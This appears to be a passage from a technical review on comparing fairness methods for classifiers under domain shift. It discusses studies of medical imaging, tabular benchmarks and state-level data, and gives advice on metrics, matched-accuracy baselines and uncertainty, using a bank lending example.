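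Post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's predictions, has the second-smallest gap under demographic parity but only the fifth-smallest under equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. Its results vary a lot between runs. Its demographic parity gap is 0.012 smaller than STABLE's (only 1.3 standard errors), while its equal opportunity gap is 0.035 larger (more than three standard errors). So the data support STABLE's lead over post-processing under equal opportunity, but not post-processing's lead over STABLE under demographic parity.

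The fairness constraints only partly carried over to the new states. Post-processing, STABLE and constrained ERM all used a tolerance of 0.01 in training, but their average DP gaps in the new states were four to eight times that. These gaps were still much smaller than ordinary ERM's, and the three methods were at least as accurate, so a fairness constraint doesn't have to reduce accuracy in the target domain.

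Shifty has by far the smallest gaps and would rank first by DP gap alone. However, its overall selection rate is about 40 percentage points from the chosen level in at least one state, and its accuracy is ten points below ERM's. This pattern suggests that it gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

The design favours ERM and STABLE on rate error. The chosen level is ERM's average prediction in California, which helps ERM. Taturyan and colleagues tuned STABLE to minimise this error in the three validation states, so its low error in the test states is less surprising than its small gap in true positive rates.

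The results also show that the states differ in much more than their racial mix. If only the mix changed, a graph of the overall selection rate against the share of White residents would have a slope equal to the DP gap. For post-processing the slope is 0.217 and the gap is 0.040, while for ERM the slope is 0.041 and the gap is 0.122. STABLE's guarantee covers only a change in the mix, so the theory doesn't fully explain its success in this experiment.

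### Choosing by source-domain results

The most direct test of selection rules is *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The team trained 3,456 models to detect three conditions or a healthy chest, using chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the rate of errors that would leave a sick patient untreated.

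Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over far less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the sensitive attribute, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

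A simple identity shows why the gap in the source isn't enough:

target gap = source gap + (change in group A's error rate) − (change in group B's error rate)

The gaps here are signed. A developer who picks the model with the smallest source gap controls only the first term. For example, a model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between women and men there. On the Boston images, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

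Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also favors models whose gaps were underestimated by chance. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest measured gap will then average about 0.01, although the chosen model is no fairer than the others. The developer should measure the chosen model's gap again on data that was not used to choose it.

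Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules over 42 combinations of target dataset, task and attribute. They kept only models whose source AUC was within 5% of the best ERM model's, then applied each rule to those models. They judged a rule by how much larger the chosen model's target gap was than the smallest available.

Choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about group membership worked better than choosing the one with the smallest source gap. The researchers measured this by freezing each model's features and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. Lower accuracy meant that the model encoded less about group. This rule probably worked better because a model can learn a link between group and disease that exists only at the source hospital, and a model that barely encodes group has less opportunity to use such a link.

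The published p-values overstate the evidence for this rule. The p-value for the comparison with the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³. With 42 results for each rule, an exact version of this test could not give a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every result for one rule beat every result for the other. The researchers probably counted their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. Taking more resamples would then lower the p-value without adding any hospitals, so the rule is better treated as a promising result from one set of hospitals.

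Lian and colleagues' group penalty reduces what the features reveal about group, though only among cases with the same label and domain. On its own, it lowered the equalized-odds violation by 0.4 points on CelebA, 0.2 on AffectNet and 2.3 on Jigsaw. Adding the domain penalty lowered it by 6 to 8.1 points. The study didn't test a selection rule, but its results suggest that hiding group membership does little for fairness in a new domain if the features still depend on the source.

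Method names can be misleading because studies may use the same method for different purposes. Yang and colleagues used DANN to remove information about group, and it had the smallest target gaps of the training methods in their study. Lian and colleagues used DANN in its original form, to remove information about the source domain, and its equalized-odds violation was higher than ERM's on two of the three datasets.

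### How far a ranking carries over

Some fairness measures tend to rank models in opposite orders even within one hospital. Among Yang and colleagues' models for identifying healthy chests, those with smaller gaps in false positive rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, the distance between the scores and the observed frequencies. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Models with smaller gaps in false positive rates also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how well a model identifies positive cases. Other measures mostly agree. For example, models with large gaps in missed disease usually had large gaps in false alarms too.

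Rankings also change between datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets. Combining each dataset with its sensitive attributes gave 136 scenarios. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times on each scenario, for a total of 5,440 models. They measured balanced accuracy, F1 score, DP gap and equalized-odds gap.

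Three methods tended to rank well, but none was consistently best, and methods often changed a score by no more than 0.01. One of the three, LFR, sometimes failed to produce a usable model. The tests used ordinary splits of one dataset into training and test data, so rankings are unstable even without a change of domain.

Simson and colleagues then looked for properties of the data that predict how well a method will work. For the equalized-odds gap, how well the other features predict a person's group was important for all seven methods, while the difference in base rates mattered a lot for some and hardly at all for others. Developers can compute both properties from source data and give more weight to benchmarks that resemble their own case.

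They also searched for scenarios in which the methods behave as differently as possible. They found 22, each from a different dataset and each negatively correlated, on average, with those already chosen. Because these scenarios were chosen to be extreme, a typical pair of datasets will agree more. But they show that a paper with four or five datasets could rank the methods in almost any order, depending on which datasets it uses.

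Even a small change to one dataset can reverse a conclusion. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generate "neighbouring" datasets from causal graphs, which are diagrams showing how variables influence each other. Several graphs often fit the same data equally well. For the Adult census data, one graph has gender influencing occupation and another has occupation influencing gender.

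Leaving out features when training a model often increased the gap in true positive rates in data generated from the first graph, by up to 0.15, but always reduced it in data from the second, by up to 0.13. The researchers also tested two established post-processing methods on neighbouring datasets and found that their effects on fairness were usually not robust.

### Setting up a comparison

Suppose the bank has data from five cities and plans to open in a sixth. It can choose a method by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, holding out each of the five in turn. This is closer to the real problem than a random split within each city, although the sixth city may differ from the five in ways they don't differ from each other.

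The measure should follow from the decision the bank will make.

| Decision | Measures that need no target labels | Measures that need target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | DP gap and DP ratio at that threshold | Gaps in true and false positive rates |
| Ranking, with no threshold | AUC_fair | xAUC disparity and within-group AUC gap |
| Threshold that will change | Largest DP gap, or average gap, over the likely range | Largest gaps in true and false positive rates over that range |

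When the number of places is fixed, selection depends on how applicants rank rather than on their absolute scores. If a college admits its top 500 applicants every year, an equal fall in everyone's scores changes nobody's outcome, but it would change many outcomes if the college used a fixed cutoff score. The college should therefore compare groups' selection rates when the top 500 are admitted in each test domain, rather than at a threshold carried over from the source domain.

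The measures in the table's second and third columns assess different things, so the bank shouldn't choose one from the second column just because labels are missing. Even after the loans in the sixth city have ended, the bank learns only whether approved applicants repaid. It can't compute a true positive rate without knowing how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The held-out cities have the same problem if their records cover only approved borrowers.

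The methods being compared also need the same information. *FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to adapt quickly to a new domain from a few examples. If such a method is given labelled cases from the target domain and the others aren't, its better result may come from the extra data. A comparison should also report how many runs failed. Taturyan and colleagues discarded runs in which Shifty found no solution, up to five out of ten at some settings on two smaller datasets, so the averages describe only the runs that worked.

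### Comparing at matched accuracy

A method can reduce its DP gap by making its predictions less useful. The bank can check for this with a crude baseline. Its original classifier is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.18, and refusing everybody is 55% accurate with a gap of 0. If the bank refuses a random half of applicants and uses the classifier for the rest, the expected accuracy is 67.5% and the expected gap is 0.09. A fairness method that also has a gap of 0.09 is worth considering only if its accuracy is clearly above 67.5%.

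The same calculation works for any two models. Suppose model A is 84% accurate with a gap of 0.12, model B is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.04, and model C is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.10. Using A for a random half of applicants and B for the rest also gives 82% accuracy, but with a gap of at most 0.08. C is therefore worse than this mixture, even though its accuracy and gap both lie between those of A and B. The bank may not want to decide loans partly at random, but the mixture is still a reasonable standard for comparison.

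The accuracies have to match in the target domain, but the developer can only match them in the source. Yang and colleagues' cutoff for source AUC was a reasonable substitute because AUC transferred well between their hospitals. The bank can check whether models whose accuracies match in the training cities also match in a held-out city.

Evaluations should report gaps and accuracy alongside each group's selection rate and, where labels exist, its base rate. For two groups, these four rates are enough to calculate the DP gap, the DP ratio and the lowest total error possible at that gap. A reader could also recognize a model like Shifty immediately, because both selection rates would be close to 0 or close to 1.

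### Domains and uncertainty

An average over domains can hide large differences between them. In *FADE*, Lin, Li and colleagues generate artificial training data without group information. They tested their method on the Adult data, using each racial category in turn as the target domain. The table shows the DP gaps of FADE and two competing methods.

| Target domain | FADE | FGAN | FDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
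| White | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Black | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Other | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.09** | **0.12** |

FDisCo has the largest average gap, but only because of its 0.31 gap in the White domain. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, its gap is less than a third of FADE's. FADE and FGAN have the same average gap, and each has the smaller gap in two domains. FADE is the better choice for most purposes because its average accuracy is 84.55%, compared with 78.99% for FGAN. Someone who cares most about the worst domain might hesitate to choose it, since its largest gap is 0.17 and FGAN's is 0.14.

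The bank should report uncertainty for the difference between two methods as well as for each method. Both methods are usually tested on the same people, so an unusual sample affects both results. The bank can resample its test applicants many times, compute each method's gap on each resample, and record the difference. It should also retrain each method several times, because results can vary a lot from run to run, as they did for post-processing in Taturyan and colleagues' study.

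Neither step shows whether a result will hold in another domain. For that, the relevant sample size is the number of domains, which is often tiny. If two methods are equally good and the domains are independent, each has a 1 in 16 chance of beating the other in all four styles of Face4FairShifts. With 11 states, the chance of winning in at least nine is about 3%. The domains in these tests aren't fully independent, because several results rely on the same training data, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. With only five cities, the bank can often rule out a few bad methods but can't tell which of the others is best.
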